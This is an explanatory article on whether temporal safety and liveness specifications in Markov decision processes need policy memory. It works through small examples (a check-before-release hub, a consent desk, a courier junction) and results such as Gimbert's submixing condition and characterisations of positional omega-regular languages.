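# Do safety specifications for learned agents require memory? Temporal specifications in Markov decision processes and memoryless reward-maximising policies

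## What does it mean for a specification to need memory?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to its next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, uses this model. After every step the agent receives a number called the reward, and it learns to maximise the long-run sum or average of these rewards.

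A temporal specification instead defines an agent's task by a rule, such as "never enter this room" or "check before you release", that sorts whole courses of behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Such rules come from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct. Researchers have brought them into reinforcement learning because writing a good reward function by hand is slow and error-prone. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem.

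An agent can follow some temporal specifications as well as possible by looking only at the current state, but for others it has to remember part of what has happened. This matters for trained agents because, in a finite MDP whose reward depends only on the current step, some optimal policy ignores the past. An agent can therefore maximise its reward without remembering what it needs to follow a safety rule.

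### Environments, runs and policies

An MDP has a finite set S of states, including an initial state s₀, and a finite set A of actions, some of which may be unavailable in some states. Its transition function T gives the probability T(s, a)(s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. To connect the MDP with rules stated in words, the modeller adds atomic propositions, which are elementary statements such as "a check is under way", and a labelling function L that assigns to each state the set of propositions true there. A run is an infinite sequence s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, … in which every step has positive probability. A task that ends also has an infinite run, which repeats the last state forever.

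Each run produces an infinite sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and a specification is a set of such sequences. It is defined over labels, not states, so the same specification can apply in many environments.

A policy maps each history (a finite beginning of a run) to a probability distribution over the actions available in the history's last state. The policy is pure if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and randomised otherwise. It is memoryless if the distribution depends only on the history's last state. A pure memoryless policy is therefore a table with one action for each state. Much of the theory comes from the study of games on graphs, where an MDP counts as a one-player game. Researchers in that field call policies "strategies", specifications "objectives", and memoryless policies "positional" or "stationary" strategies.

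Finite-memory policies, which keep a bounded summary of the history, lie between memoryless policies and unrestricted ones. Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues (2021), in *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games*, build them on a memory skeleton, which consists of a finite set of memory states, an initial memory state, and an update rule that determines the next memory state from the current one and the latest label. The policy chooses its action from the pair of environment state and memory state. Two memory states store one bit. The policies based on a skeleton with a single memory state are exactly the memoryless ones, because that skeleton stores nothing. Since the update rule reads labels rather than the states of a particular environment, the same skeleton can be used in every MDP.

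Engineers have reasons to prefer small memory skeletons. In *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, Randour (2025) reports the general view that simple controllers are easier to design and understand, and cheaper to build and maintain, but doubts that the number of memory states captures everything simplicity might mean.

Under a fixed policy, the run satisfies a specification φ with a definite probability, which the agent aims to maximise. The value of φ in an MDP is the supremum of this probability over all policies, including those with unlimited memory and randomisation, and a policy is optimal if it attains the value. An optimal policy can still be unreliable. If no policy satisfies φ with probability greater than 0.1, a policy that satisfies it with probability 0.1 is optimal.

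### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement: safety, which means that nothing bad happens, and liveness, which means that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definitions that are still standard. A specification is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies it. "No release before a check" is a safety property because an early release violates it whatever happens next. "Eventually a release" is a liveness property because the release can still happen however long the agent has waited.

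Alpern and Schneider also proved that every specification is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Only the trivial specification, which accepts every sequence, is both. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) studies what it calls guarantee properties, those that a finite beginning can always confirm, and notes that they too could formalise Lamport's idea of liveness. "Eventually a release" is a guarantee property, while "infinitely many checks" is a liveness property but not a guarantee property, since no finite number of checks confirms it.

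This technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. A requirement that a controller keep reporting to its operator is a liveness property, even if someone's safety depends on it. Baier and Katoen (2008) observe in *Principles of Model Checking* that a system can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. Designers therefore pair safety properties with liveness properties that require some progress.

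The simplest safety properties are invariants, conditions that each visited state must meet on its own, such as "the two traffic lights are never green together". Others also depend on what happened earlier. Baier and Katoen give the example of a cash machine that must not pay out before the customer has entered a correct PIN. Someone who sees only that the machine is paying out cannot tell whether it has broken the rule, because they don't know whether the customer entered a correct PIN first.

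Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for the verification of programs, is the usual notation for such rules. Its formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators that refer to time:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | Always: p holds at every step | G ¬alarm: the alarm never sounds |
| F p | Eventually: p holds at some step, now or later | F release: a release takes place |
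| p U q | Until: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | ¬release U check: a check takes place, and no release precedes it |
| p W q | Weak until: as p U q, except that q may never come, and then p holds forever | ¬release W check: no release precedes a check, and there may be no check at all |

The operators nest, so GF check means "infinitely many checks". Until is weak until plus the liveness property F q, since p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a specification that is neither safety nor liveness, and split it into the same two parts.

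Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular specification, meaning one that a finite automaton on infinite sequences can recognise. Some omega-regular specifications cannot be expressed in LTL, such as the rule that a check takes place at every even-numbered step, whatever happens at the others. Rules that require unbounded counting are not omega-regular. Baier and Katoen describe a drinks machine that must never have dispensed more drinks than it has received coins. This is a safety property, but no finite automaton can track a credit that may grow without limit.

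Among the automata for this class, deterministic parity automata are the most convenient for questions about memory. Such an automaton reads one label at a time, and its current state and that label determine the next state. Each transition has a number, and the automaton accepts a sequence if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. (Kazemi and colleagues require an odd number, which only shifts the numbering by one.) One state is enough for "infinitely many checks", with transitions numbered 2 when the label contains a check and 1 when it does not. Determinism matters because it makes the automaton's state depend only on the past. With a nondeterministic automaton, as Kazemi and colleagues point out, the best choice among the possible transitions may depend on future events, which an agent has no access to.

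### The exact question

A specification needs memory if, in at least one finite MDP, no memoryless policy is optimal for it. Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues state the condition for pure memoryless policies. A more lenient version also allows memoryless policies that randomise.

The definition covers every finite MDP, so a single environment in which every memoryless policy falls short is enough to prove that a specification needs memory. Such an environment can be very small. A specification that needs memory in this sense may still need none in a particular building. For example, if the only way to the release room leads through the checking room, any agent that releases has checked, whether or not it remembers doing so.

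In *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?*, Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues (2022) require one policy to be optimal from all starting states at once. They note that this stricter requirement can call for a more complex policy than each starting state would on its own. It makes no difference in the two environments below, since each has a single starting state.

### Check before release

An agent stands at a hub and has two actions. The action "check" leads to a checking room, whose label is check and whose only exit leads back to the hub. The action "release" leads to a final state with the label release, where the run stays forever. The specification is "no release before a check, and eventually a release", which in LTL reads

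(¬release W check) ∧ F release.

The agent has a choice only at the hub, so there are two pure memoryless policies. Under one, the agent checks at every visit to the hub and alternates between the hub and the checking room without ever releasing. Under the other, it releases at the first visit, before any check. Both policies satisfy the specification with probability 0.

One bit of memory raises the probability to 1. The memory starts as "unchecked" and changes to "checked", for good, when the label check appears. At the hub the agent checks if the memory is "unchecked" and releases if it is "checked". The run then goes from the hub to the checking room, back to the hub, and on to the release. (A memoryless policy that randomises at the hub can do better than 0, though it never reaches 1.)

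An agent can satisfy either half of the specification without memory. One that always checks satisfies "no release before a check" with probability 1, and one that releases at once satisfies "eventually a release" with probability 1. The full specification needs memory because it requires different actions on different visits to the same state. Randour's survey contains a closely related example, in which an agent at a junction must see each of two colours infinitely often. That agent also needs one bit of memory, to alternate between the two branches.

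An automaton for the specification already contains the bit. Since no state of this environment has both labels, four automaton states suffice: "unchecked", "checked", "done" and "failed". A check leads from "unchecked" to "checked". A release leads from "unchecked" to "failed" and from "checked" to "done", and the automaton never leaves "failed" or "done". Transitions into or within "done" are numbered 2 and all others 1, so the automaton accepts exactly those sequences in which a release follows a check. The states "unchecked" and "checked" are the two memory states of the successful policy. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) obtains memory in the same way for omega-regular specifications in general, using a policy that chooses its action from the environment state and the automaton's current state.

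### Consent at the desk

In the first environment, the agent needs memory to satisfy a liveness requirement. A second environment shows that the current state can also be insufficient when the agent only has prohibitions to respect.

At the start, chance decides with probability 1/2 each whether there is consent for record A or for record B. The run passes through a state with the label consentA or consentB accordingly. Both of these states lead to the same desk. There the agent must open one of the two records, and the run ends in a final state with the label openA or openB. The specification is "never open the record without consent":

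(¬openA W consentA) ∧ (¬openB W consentB).

This is a pure safety property. If the agent opens record A after consent was given only for record B, it violates the property at that step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

A memoryless policy has one distribution for the desk, whatever came before. Let p be the probability that the agent opens record A. With probability 1/2 the consent was for A, and the agent then acts correctly with probability p. With probability 1/2 it was for B, and the agent acts correctly with probability 1 − p. The probability of success is

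½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. Every memoryless policy, pure or randomised, therefore succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. A policy with one bit succeeds with probability 1: it stores which consent label appeared and opens that record.

The example depends on the agent having to open a record at the desk. If it could also wait there indefinitely, it could obey the rule without any memory by never opening anything, which is Baier and Katoen's easy way out. Such an agent would be useless to anyone who wanted a record. Requiring the agent to eventually open one would make the bit necessary again, since waiting forever would then fail and the agent still couldn't tell from the desk which record to open.

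### The choice of state

Memoryless policies fail in both environments because two histories that require different actions end in the same state. Whoever builds the model decides whether the histories end in the same state.

Suppose the modeller splits the desk into two states, one reached after consent for A and the other after consent for B. The new MDP describes the same situation with one more state, and a pure memoryless policy now succeeds with probability 1. Splitting the hub into one state before the first check and another after it has the same effect. For any omega-regular specification, the modeller can attach the current state of a deterministic parity automaton to each environment state, and the resulting product MDP always has an optimal memoryless policy. In the extreme case, the state is the entire history, so every policy is memoryless by definition, but there are infinitely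 many states.

The single desk is a proper MDP state because it satisfies the Markov property, which requires a state to contain everything about the past that matters for predicting what happens next. Opening record A leads to the same final state with the same probability whichever consent came first, so the desk and the action are enough to make that prediction. The missing information affects only whether the run is acceptable, which the Markov property does not cover. A modeller who chooses states to predict the environment can therefore easily leave out a fact that only the specification makes relevant.

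Whether an agent needs memory therefore depends on the chosen set of states. Two people describing the same device may disagree about whether a memoryless agent can follow the consent rule if one counts the stored consent as part of the environment and the other as part of the agent. The definition of a specification that needs memory avoids this ambiguity because it ranges over all finite MDPs. A modeller can split the desk in one model, but the model with a single desk is still a finite MDP, and no memoryless policy is optimal in it.

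## Which specifications can be met without memory?

If a specification is to avoid a set of states, reach a set, reach one set before another, visit a set infinitely often, or eventually stay in a set forever, every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is both pure and memoryless. The same is true for parity and Rabin conditions, which combine the last two. These results require proofs that cover every finite MDP, whereas a single MDP is enough to show that a specification needs memory.

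### Reaching a set of states

The simplest case in which the agent has to get something done is F goal. Let v(s) be the value of this specification when the run starts in state s. In a goal state v(s) = 1, and in every other state

v(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a)(s′) · v(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. This is the optimality equation: the best the agent can do from s is to take the best action and continue as well as possible. Call an action value-preserving if it attains the maximum. An obvious memoryless policy is to take some value-preserving action in each state.

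That policy can fail, for example when the goal in the environment with the hub and the checking room is a release. Both states have value 1, because the agent can still release later from either one. Checking therefore preserves the value just as releasing does, so an agent could check forever and never release. The policy must also make progress towards the goal. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) contains a three-state example of the same problem.

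The first step of the proof is to show that value-preserving actions can lead to the goal from every state with positive value. Let U be the set of states from which the agent cannot reach the goal by value-preserving actions alone. Suppose that some state in U has positive value, let m be the highest value in U, and let Z be the set of states in U with value m. A value-preserving action taken in Z leads only to states in U. Their values average m and none exceeds m, so they all lie in Z. Any other action taken in Z lowers the expected value by at least some fixed δ > 0, because there are only finitely many states and actions. An agent that starts in Z and uses only value-preserving actions therefore stays in Z and never reaches the goal. If it ever uses another action, it succeeds from then on with probability at most m − δ. Either way, its probability of success is below m by at least a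 fixed amount, which contradicts the assumption that states in Z have value m.

The second step is to construct the policy. For each state s with positive value, let d(s) be the smallest number of steps in which value-preserving actions can lead from s to the goal with positive probability. In s, the policy takes a value-preserving action that has a possible successor at distance d(s) − 1. In states of value 0, it takes any action. From any state of positive value, the run has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching the goal within |S| steps. With probability 1, it therefore eventually reaches either the goal or a state of value 0. If we treat the goal states as final, the expected value of the current state remains v(s₀), because every action preserves the value. In the limit, the current value is 1 if the run has reached the goal and 0 if it has not, so its expectation is the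 probability of reaching the goal. That probability is therefore v(s₀), and the policy is optimal.

Bertrand and colleagues also show that a linear program finds the values, and with them an optimal policy, in polynomial time. They describe discounting as another way to avoid the trap. If reaching the goal after i steps earns a reward of λⁱ, for some λ between 0 and 1, every delay reduces the reward, and any policy that takes maximising actions is optimal for this discounted reward.

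### Avoiding a set, and reaching one set before another

The trap does not exist for the specification G ¬bad, because an agent that only has to avoid bad states can cycle among other states forever without violating it. Let r(s) be the lowest probability (strictly, the infimum) over all policies of reaching a bad state from s, and let the policy take in each state any action that minimises the expected r of the next state. If we treat bad states as final, the expected value of r after n steps is still r(s₀). Since r is 1 in bad states and never negative elsewhere, the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most r(s₀). This holds for every n, so the policy is optimal.

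The specification "reach a goal state, and no bad state before it", written ¬bad U goal, reduces to reachability. The first visit to a goal or bad state settles whether the run satisfies the formula, so the modeller can make all these states final. (A state that is both counts as a goal, because "until" restricts only the steps before it.) In the new MDP, the agent only has to reach a goal state. The weak version, ¬bad W goal, reduces to avoidance in the same way. A rule that only sets an order, such as "no release before a check", therefore never needs memory, whether or not the check is compulsory.

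The reduction fails if the bad states remain forbidden after the goal. Suppose that a courier robot must deliver a parcel and never crash, before or after the delivery (G ¬crash ∧ F delivery). On the way to a junction, it makes the delivery with probability 1/2. At the junction it can park or enter a risky corridor, where it makes a delivery with probability 1/2 and crashes otherwise. Once it has parked, delivered in the corridor or crashed, its state no longer changes.

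A robot that has already delivered should park, and it then succeeds with certainty. One that has not delivered should enter the corridor, since parking would be a sure failure. With one bit of memory the robot succeeds with probability ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = ¾. If it is memoryless and parks with probability p, it succeeds with probability

½ · (p + ½(1 − p)) + ½ · ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. Under the weaker rule ¬crash U delivery, always entering the corridor would be optimal, because a crash after the delivery would no longer count. Reinforcement-learning tasks that ask an agent to reach a goal safely can mean either rule, and they agree when the episode ends at the goal.

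### End components

Specifications such as "visit the charging station infinitely often" depend on a run's long-term behaviour. The main tool for studying them is the end component, which Bertrand and colleagues credit to Luca de Alfaro's 1997 thesis. An end component is a non-empty set C of states where each state has at least one action that is certain to keep the run inside C, and the agent can get from every state of C to every other using only such actions. In the hub environment, the hub and the checking room together form an end component, and the final state forms another on its own. The hub and the final state do not form one together, because the agent cannot return from the final state to the hub. Chatterjee (2012) presents end components as generalising both the strongly connected components of a graph and the closed recurrent sets of a Markov chain, which are the sets that a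 chain never leaves and keeps traversing.

One reason end components are useful is that, for any state b in an end component C, a pure memoryless policy can stay in C and visit b infinitely often with probability 1. An agent that chooses at random among the actions that keep it in C reaches b with probability 1, so the maximum probability of reaching b without leaving C is 1. By the reachability theorem, a pure memoryless policy attains this maximum. At b, the policy can take any action that stays in C, and the agent then returns to b with probability 1.

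The second fact is that under every policy, with or without memory, the set of states visited infinitely often is an end component with probability 1. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s infinitely often, and this leads to s′ with probability q > 0. Each attempt has the same chance q, so with probability 1 the run also visits s′ infinitely often. The actions that the agent keeps using therefore lead only to states that it keeps visiting. From some point on, the run uses only these states and actions and keeps returning to each state, so it can get from any of them to any other.

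The first fact concerns one chosen state, but a randomised memoryless policy can visit every state in C infinitely often, which a pure one often cannot do. This follows from an equivalent definition in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012), by which a set is an end component exactly when some memoryless policy, possibly randomised, makes it a closed recurrent set.

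### Büchi, co-Büchi and parity conditions

The specification GF b, known as a Büchi condition, requires infinitely many visits to states labelled b. An end component is good if it contains a state labelled b, and W is the union of all good end components. If a run satisfies GF b, then with probability 1 the states it visits infinitely often form a good end component, so the run enters W. The probability that a policy satisfies GF b is therefore at most the probability that it reaches W.

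A pure memoryless policy attains this bound. Outside W, it follows an optimal policy for reaching W. Inside W, it repeatedly heads for a chosen b-state. These instructions cannot conflict, because the union of two overlapping end components is also an end component, so maximal ones never overlap. An MDP may have exponentially many end components but at most |S| maximal ones, and Bertrand and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them.

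A co-Büchi condition, FG c, requires the run to stay in states with label c from some point on. The proof is the same, except that the good end components are those containing only c-states. Once inside one, the agent only has to stay there.

A parity condition assigns numbers directly to the labels and requires the largest number that occurs infinitely often to be even, which is the acceptance rule of parity automata. Büchi conditions use the numbers 1 and 2, and co-Büchi conditions use 0 and 1. An end component is good if its largest number is even. The pasting takes more care here because a good end component with largest number 2 may overlap a bad one with largest number 3, and their union is bad.

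Bertrand and colleagues resolve this by giving each state a level, the smallest even number i such that the state belongs to an end component with largest number i. In a state of level i, the agent stays inside the largest such component and heads for a chosen state with number i. The level never rises during a run, so it eventually settles at some i. From then on, i occurs infinitely often and no larger number occurs. In states outside all good end components, which have no level, the agent follows an optimal policy for reaching a good one. This theorem is why an optimal memoryless policy always exists in the product of an MDP with a deterministic parity automaton.

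### A condition that covers many cases at once

Each of these proofs uses the details of its specification. In *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes* (2007), Hugo Gimbert looked for a property that they share. In his setting, the agent maximises the expected value of a payoff φ, a bounded, measurable function that assigns a real number to each infinite sequence. A specification is the special case in which φ is 1 on acceptable sequences and 0 on all others.

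Gimbert's condition has two parts. The payoff must be prefix-independent, so that adding or removing a finite beginning never changes it. It must also be submixing, which refers to shuffles of sequences. A sequence w is a shuffle of u and v if one can cut u and v into finite pieces, u = u₀u₁u₂… and v = v₀v₁v₂…, such that w = u₀v₀u₁v₁u₂v₂…. The payoff is submixing if every such shuffle satisfies

φ(w) ≤ max(φ(u), φ(v)).

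Gimbert proved that if a payoff is prefix-independent and submixing, every finite MDP has a pure memoryless policy that is optimal for that payoff. A specification is submixing if interleaving two unacceptable sequences never produces an acceptable one.

The proof is by induction on the number of choices, Σ (|A(s)| − 1), where A(s) is the set of actions available in s. If this number is 0, the agent has only one policy, which is pure and memoryless. Otherwise, take a state s with at least two actions and divide them into two non-empty groups. Keeping only the first group at s gives a smaller MDP M₀, and keeping only the second gives M₁. By the induction hypothesis, both have pure memoryless optimal policies. Let v₀ and v₁ be the values of s in M₀ and M₁. We still have to show that the agent gains nothing from having both groups available, so that the value of s in the original MDP is max(v₀,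 v₁). An optimal policy for the better of the two smaller MDPs is then also optimal in the original.

To see this, let the agent start in s under any policy, with unlimited memory, and cut its run at every visit to s. Each piece begins with an action from one of the two groups. There are two cases:

- From some visit to s onwards, the agent uses only one group, perhaps because it never returns to s. The rest of the run is then a run of M₀ or M₁. Prefix-independence makes everything earlier irrelevant, and the expected payoff is at most max(v₀, v₁).
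- The agent uses both groups infinitely often. Joining the pieces of the first group gives an infinite run of M₀, and joining those of the second gives one of M₁. The original run is a shuffle of the two. Each of them returns to s infinitely often, and Gimbert shows with a zero–one law that such a run of M₀ has a payoff above v₀ with probability 0, and likewise for M₁ and v₁. Roughly, every return to s is a fresh start, so an agent that could exceed the value with positive probability could do so with certainty. By submixing, the payoff of the original run is at most max(v₀, v₁).

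Submixing therefore rules out any advantage from choosing different actions on different visits to the same state, which is all that memory would allow.

*Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional* (Gimbert and Kelmendi, 2018) extends the theorem to games against an opponent. Under the same two conditions, the maximising player still has an optimal strategy that is pure and memoryless.

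### Checking the condition

A Rabin condition consists of finitely many pairs of sets (Eᵢ, Fᵢ). A run satisfies the condition if, for at least one pair, it visits Eᵢ only finitely often and Fᵢ infinitely often. Rabin conditions are prefix-independent. To check submixing, let w be a shuffle of u and v that satisfies the pair (Eᵢ, Fᵢ). Then u and v both visit Eᵢ only finitely often, and at least one of them visits Fᵢ infinitely often and so satisfies the same pair. Rabin conditions therefore never need memory. Parity conditions pass the test too, because the largest number that occurs infinitely often in w is the larger of the corresponding numbers for u and v.

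The specification GF p ∧ GF q fails this condition. The sequence pqpqpq… satisfies the specification, but it is a shuffle of pppp… and qqqq…, which do not. This alone does not prove that memory is necessary, since the condition is only sufficient. But in Randour's junction environment, each colour lies on its own branch, and every pure memoryless policy takes the same branch forever, so none can satisfy the specification.

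The two examples differ in how they combine simpler requirements. Gimbert and Kelmendi observe that the maximum of several submixing payoffs is also submixing. For specifications, the maximum corresponds to "or", so joining prefix-independent, submixing specifications with "or" never makes memory necessary. Joining them with "and" can make it necessary, as in GF p ∧ GF q. The "and" case matters in practice because an agent has to obey every rule on a list of safety rules.

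The prefix-independence condition can't be dropped either, because a submixing specification can still need memory. The courier's specification is an example. It is submixing because if a shuffle contains a delivery and no crash, neither part contains a crash and at least one contains a delivery. It is a small case of the simple parity game defined by Gimbert and Zielonka (2018) in *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences*, in which the largest number that ever occurs must be even. The two specifications coincide if crashes are numbered 3, deliveries 2 and everything else 1.

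Reachability is not prefix-independent either, since removing the beginning of a run may remove its only visit to the goal. The theorem still covers reachability if the modeller makes the goal states absorbing, because reaching the goal is then the same as visiting it infinitely often.

The theorem also applies to ordinary rewards. The long-run average reward is prefix-independent, and the average over the first n steps of a shuffle is a weighted mean of the averages over its two parts, so it cannot exceed both. Gimbert also uses the condition to build new payoffs. One of them first minimises how often error states occur and, if they occur only finitely often, maximises peak performance.

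### Why the condition is not necessary

Some specifications fail the submixing test and still need no memory. Gimbert and Kelmendi give an example over the letters a and b. It rejects a sequence exactly if, after some finite beginning, it continues like

a bb a bbbb a bbbbbb …,

with two more b's in each block than in the one before. This specification is prefix-independent but not submixing. Take two copies of the displayed sequence and alternate between their blocks. The result contains every block twice, so it never settles into the forbidden pattern and is acceptable, although both copies are unacceptable.

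Yet every memoryless policy is optimal in every finite MDP, because it satisfies the specification with probability 1. Such a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain with finitely many states, which can produce a given infinite sequence with positive probability only if that sequence is eventually periodic. No forbidden sequence is eventually periodic, because its blocks keep growing, so each one has probability 0. There are only countably many forbidden sequences, so the probability that any of them occurs is also 0.

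*One-Counter Stochastic Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and Etessami, 2010) gives a less artificial example. Each state changes a running total by −1, 0 or +1, and the total must never fall without bound, like a budget that allows any finite debt. Two sequences of changes whose totals swing ever more widely in opposite directions both violate this specification, but interleaving them step by step gives a total that stays close to 0. The specification is therefore not submixing, and Brázdil and colleagues needed a separate proof that pure memoryless policies are optimal. (Gimbert and Kelmendi say that the opposite specification, that the total does fall without bound, is not submixing, but it is, as Brázdil and colleagues point out.) Necessary and sufficient conditions exist, but they are harder to check.

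### Common patterns

The table applies these results to rules that often occur in practice. "Yes" means that pure memoryless policies are enough in every finite MDP.

Two of the negative entries use variants of the courier's junction, where the agent chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble, and the better choice depends on an earlier event. In the variant for "every alarm is followed by a reset", chance decides whether an alarm sounds on the way to the junction. Parking then succeeds only if there was no alarm, while the corridor leads with equal probability to a reset or to a new alarm with no reset after it. In the variant for "no release after an alarm", a release replaces parking, and the corridor leads with equal probability to an end with no further events or to an alarm followed by a release. In both variants, the success probability is again ¾ with one bit of memory and ½ without.

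| Rule | Formula | Type | Memoryless? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never p | G ¬p | Safety | Yes | Avoidance |
| No q before p | ¬q W p | Safety | Yes | Avoidance, with p-states made final |
| Two rules of order at once | (¬q W p) ∧ (¬q′ W p′) | Safety | No | The desk with two records |
| No release after an alarm | G (alarm → G ¬release) | Safety | No | Variant of the courier's junction |
| Eventually p | F p | Liveness | Yes | Reachability |
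| First p, later q | F (p ∧ F q) | Liveness | No | The hub, with p = check and q = release |
| Every alarm is followed by a reset | G (alarm → F reset) | Liveness | No | Variant of the courier's junction |
| Infinitely often p | GF p | Liveness | Yes | Büchi |
| Finally always p | FG p | Liveness | Yes | Co-Büchi |
| If infinitely often p, then infinitely often q | GF p → GF q | Liveness | Yes | Parity: q is 2, p without q is 1, all else is 0 |
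| Infinitely often p and infinitely often q | GF p ∧ GF q | Liveness | No | Randour's junction |
| Reach q, with no p before it | ¬p U q | Both combined | Yes | Reachability, with p- and q-states made final |
| Reach q, and never p at all | G ¬p ∧ F q | Both combined | No | The courier's junction |
| Infinitely often q, and never p | G ¬p ∧ GF q | Both combined | Yes | Büchi, with each p-state replaced by a final state without q |

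## What property of a specification makes memory necessary?

An omega-regular specification can make memory necessary in two ways. First, two histories may end in the same state but leave the agent with different obligations, neither stricter than the other, as at the desk with the two records. Second, the agent may have to take a loop on some visits to a state but not on others, as at the hub, where never checking and always checking both fail. If a specification rules out both situations, a memoryless policy is enough.

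Researchers have proved this for environments without chance. These are graphs, where every action has one certain outcome, and games on graphs, where an opponent chooses the action in some states. A policy wins from a state if every run it allows from there is acceptable. In this section, a specification needs no memory if every game has a pure memoryless policy that wins from every state where some policy can win. Chance can make memory necessary even for a specification that meets this standard. The courier's specification passes every test below, but the robot still needs memory at its junction.

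### When neither side needs memory

In 2005, Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka characterised the specifications for which neither the agent nor its opponent needs memory in any finite game. The opponent aims for the complement of the specification, the set of all unacceptable sequences. Both the specification and its complement must satisfy two conditions, monotony and selectivity.

Monotony concerns two sets of continuations, each of which a finite automaton can describe. If only the first set contains an acceptable continuation after some history, there must be no history after which only the second set does. The consent rule violates monotony because only opening A is acceptable after consent for record A, and only opening B is acceptable after consent for record B.

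Selectivity applies when an agent can go round two kinds of loop, in any order and as often as it likes, and can also leave for good. It requires that if any of these runs is acceptable, there is also an acceptable run that keeps to one kind of loop forever or leaves at once. "Infinitely many p and infinitely many q" violates selectivity if one kind of loop contains only p and the other only q.

Casares and Ohlmann (2026), in *Positional ω-regular languages*, point out a corollary that makes it enough to study the agent and the opponent separately. If the agent needs no memory in finite graphs where it makes all the choices, and the same is true of the opponent, then neither needs memory in finite games where both make choices.

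The characterisation does not cover specifications that are memoryless for only one side. An example is FG ¬p ∨ FG ¬q, "from some point on no p, or from some point on no q". This is a Rabin condition, so the agent needs no memory, but its opponent, who wants infinitely many p and infinitely many q, does. Someone building a controller cares only about the agent's side, and requiring both sides to be memoryless excludes many specifications. Casares and Ohlmann recall that, among prefix-independent specifications, only parity conditions are memoryless for both sides in all games, finite and infinite.

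### Ranking histories

The residual of a history is the set of continuations that are still acceptable after it. In the environment with the hub, if a history has no check or release, its residual contains the continuations in which a release eventually happens and a check comes first. After a check, the residual contains every continuation with a release. The second set includes the first, so a check adds acceptable continuations and removes none.

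The ordering condition requires that, of any two residuals, one includes the other. Equivalently, if w is acceptable after u and w′ is acceptable after u′, then w′ must be acceptable after u or w must be acceptable after u′.

A small graph shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose that w is acceptable only after u, and w′ only after u′. The graph has two starting states, and a path labelled u from one and a path labelled u′ from the other lead to the same state, where the agent chooses between w and w′. The agent can succeed from either start, but a memoryless policy makes the same choice after both paths and fails on one. *Eve-positional languages* (Idir, 2026) uses this graph in a proof of the characterisation. The desk has the same structure, except that chance decides which path the agent takes.

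When the residuals are ordered, an agent that has forgotten its history can plan for the history with the strictest residual among those that could have led to its current state. Any continuation acceptable after that history is also acceptable after the others. At the hub, this is the history without a check. An agent that always plans for it may check at every visit and never release, so ordered residuals alone do not make memory unnecessary.

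### Removing or repeating a loop

The other two conditions deal with loops. Write vw for the sequence v followed by w, and v^ω for v repeated forever. Newman and Plummer (2026), in *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic*, require the following for all finite sequences u, v, w, x and y, of which only u and y may be empty:

- **Detour condition.** If uvwx^ω is acceptable, then uv^ω or uwx^ω is acceptable.
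- **Inner-loop condition.** If u(vwy)^ω is acceptable, then uvw^ω or u(vy)^ω is acceptable.

In the detour condition, the agent reaches a state by u, follows a loop v back to it, and then leaves by w. A memoryless agent cannot do this, because it would have to choose v on one visit and w on the next. It can only repeat the loop forever, which gives uv^ω, or leave at once, which gives uwx^ω. If neither run is acceptable, the agent needs memory.

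The hub example fails this test. Let u be empty, v the loop through the checking room, and w the path from the hub to the release. Taking the loop once and then releasing is acceptable, but repeating the loop forever and releasing without taking it are both unacceptable.

The inner-loop condition covers runs that keep returning to the same state. The agent repeats a loop vwy, where w is a shorter loop that starts and ends in the same state. A memoryless agent can either stay in w forever, which gives uvw^ω, or always skip it, which gives u(vy)^ω. At Randour's junction, let v be the branch with one colour, w the branch with the other, and y empty. Alternating between the branches satisfies the specification, but staying on w or always skipping it leaves out one colour.

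Newman and Plummer proved that, if the labels are on the transitions, an omega-regular specification needs no memory if and only if it satisfies the ordering, detour and inner-loop conditions. Colcombet and Idir (2026), in *An algebraic characterisation of Eve-positional languages*, independently found a very similar characterisation. In place of the inner-loop condition, they require that if alternating between two loops forever after u is acceptable, then repeating one of them forever after u is acceptable too.

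### Why the conditions are enough

The proof that the conditions are sufficient removes an agent's need for memory one loop at a time. In a finite graph where the agent makes all the choices, if any run from the starting state is acceptable, then some acceptable run from that state consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop repeated forever. This holds because the specification is omega-regular.

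If this run leaves each state by the same transition every time, a memoryless policy produces it. Otherwise the run returns to some state and leaves it by a different transition, and the part between the two visits is a loop. By the detour condition or the inner-loop condition, the agent can either cut out this loop or repeat it forever, and the resulting run is still acceptable. The new run is also possible in the graph, and its beginning and repeated part are together shorter than before. The agent can therefore make only finitely many such changes before reaching a run that a memoryless policy can produce.

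With several starting states, each has one such run, and two of these runs may leave a shared state by different transitions. The ordering condition resolves the conflict because, among the histories with which the runs first reach that state, one has the smallest residual. The continuation that follows this history is acceptable after all the others, so every run can adopt it. Newman and Plummer repeat both steps, state by state, until a single memoryless policy produces all the runs.

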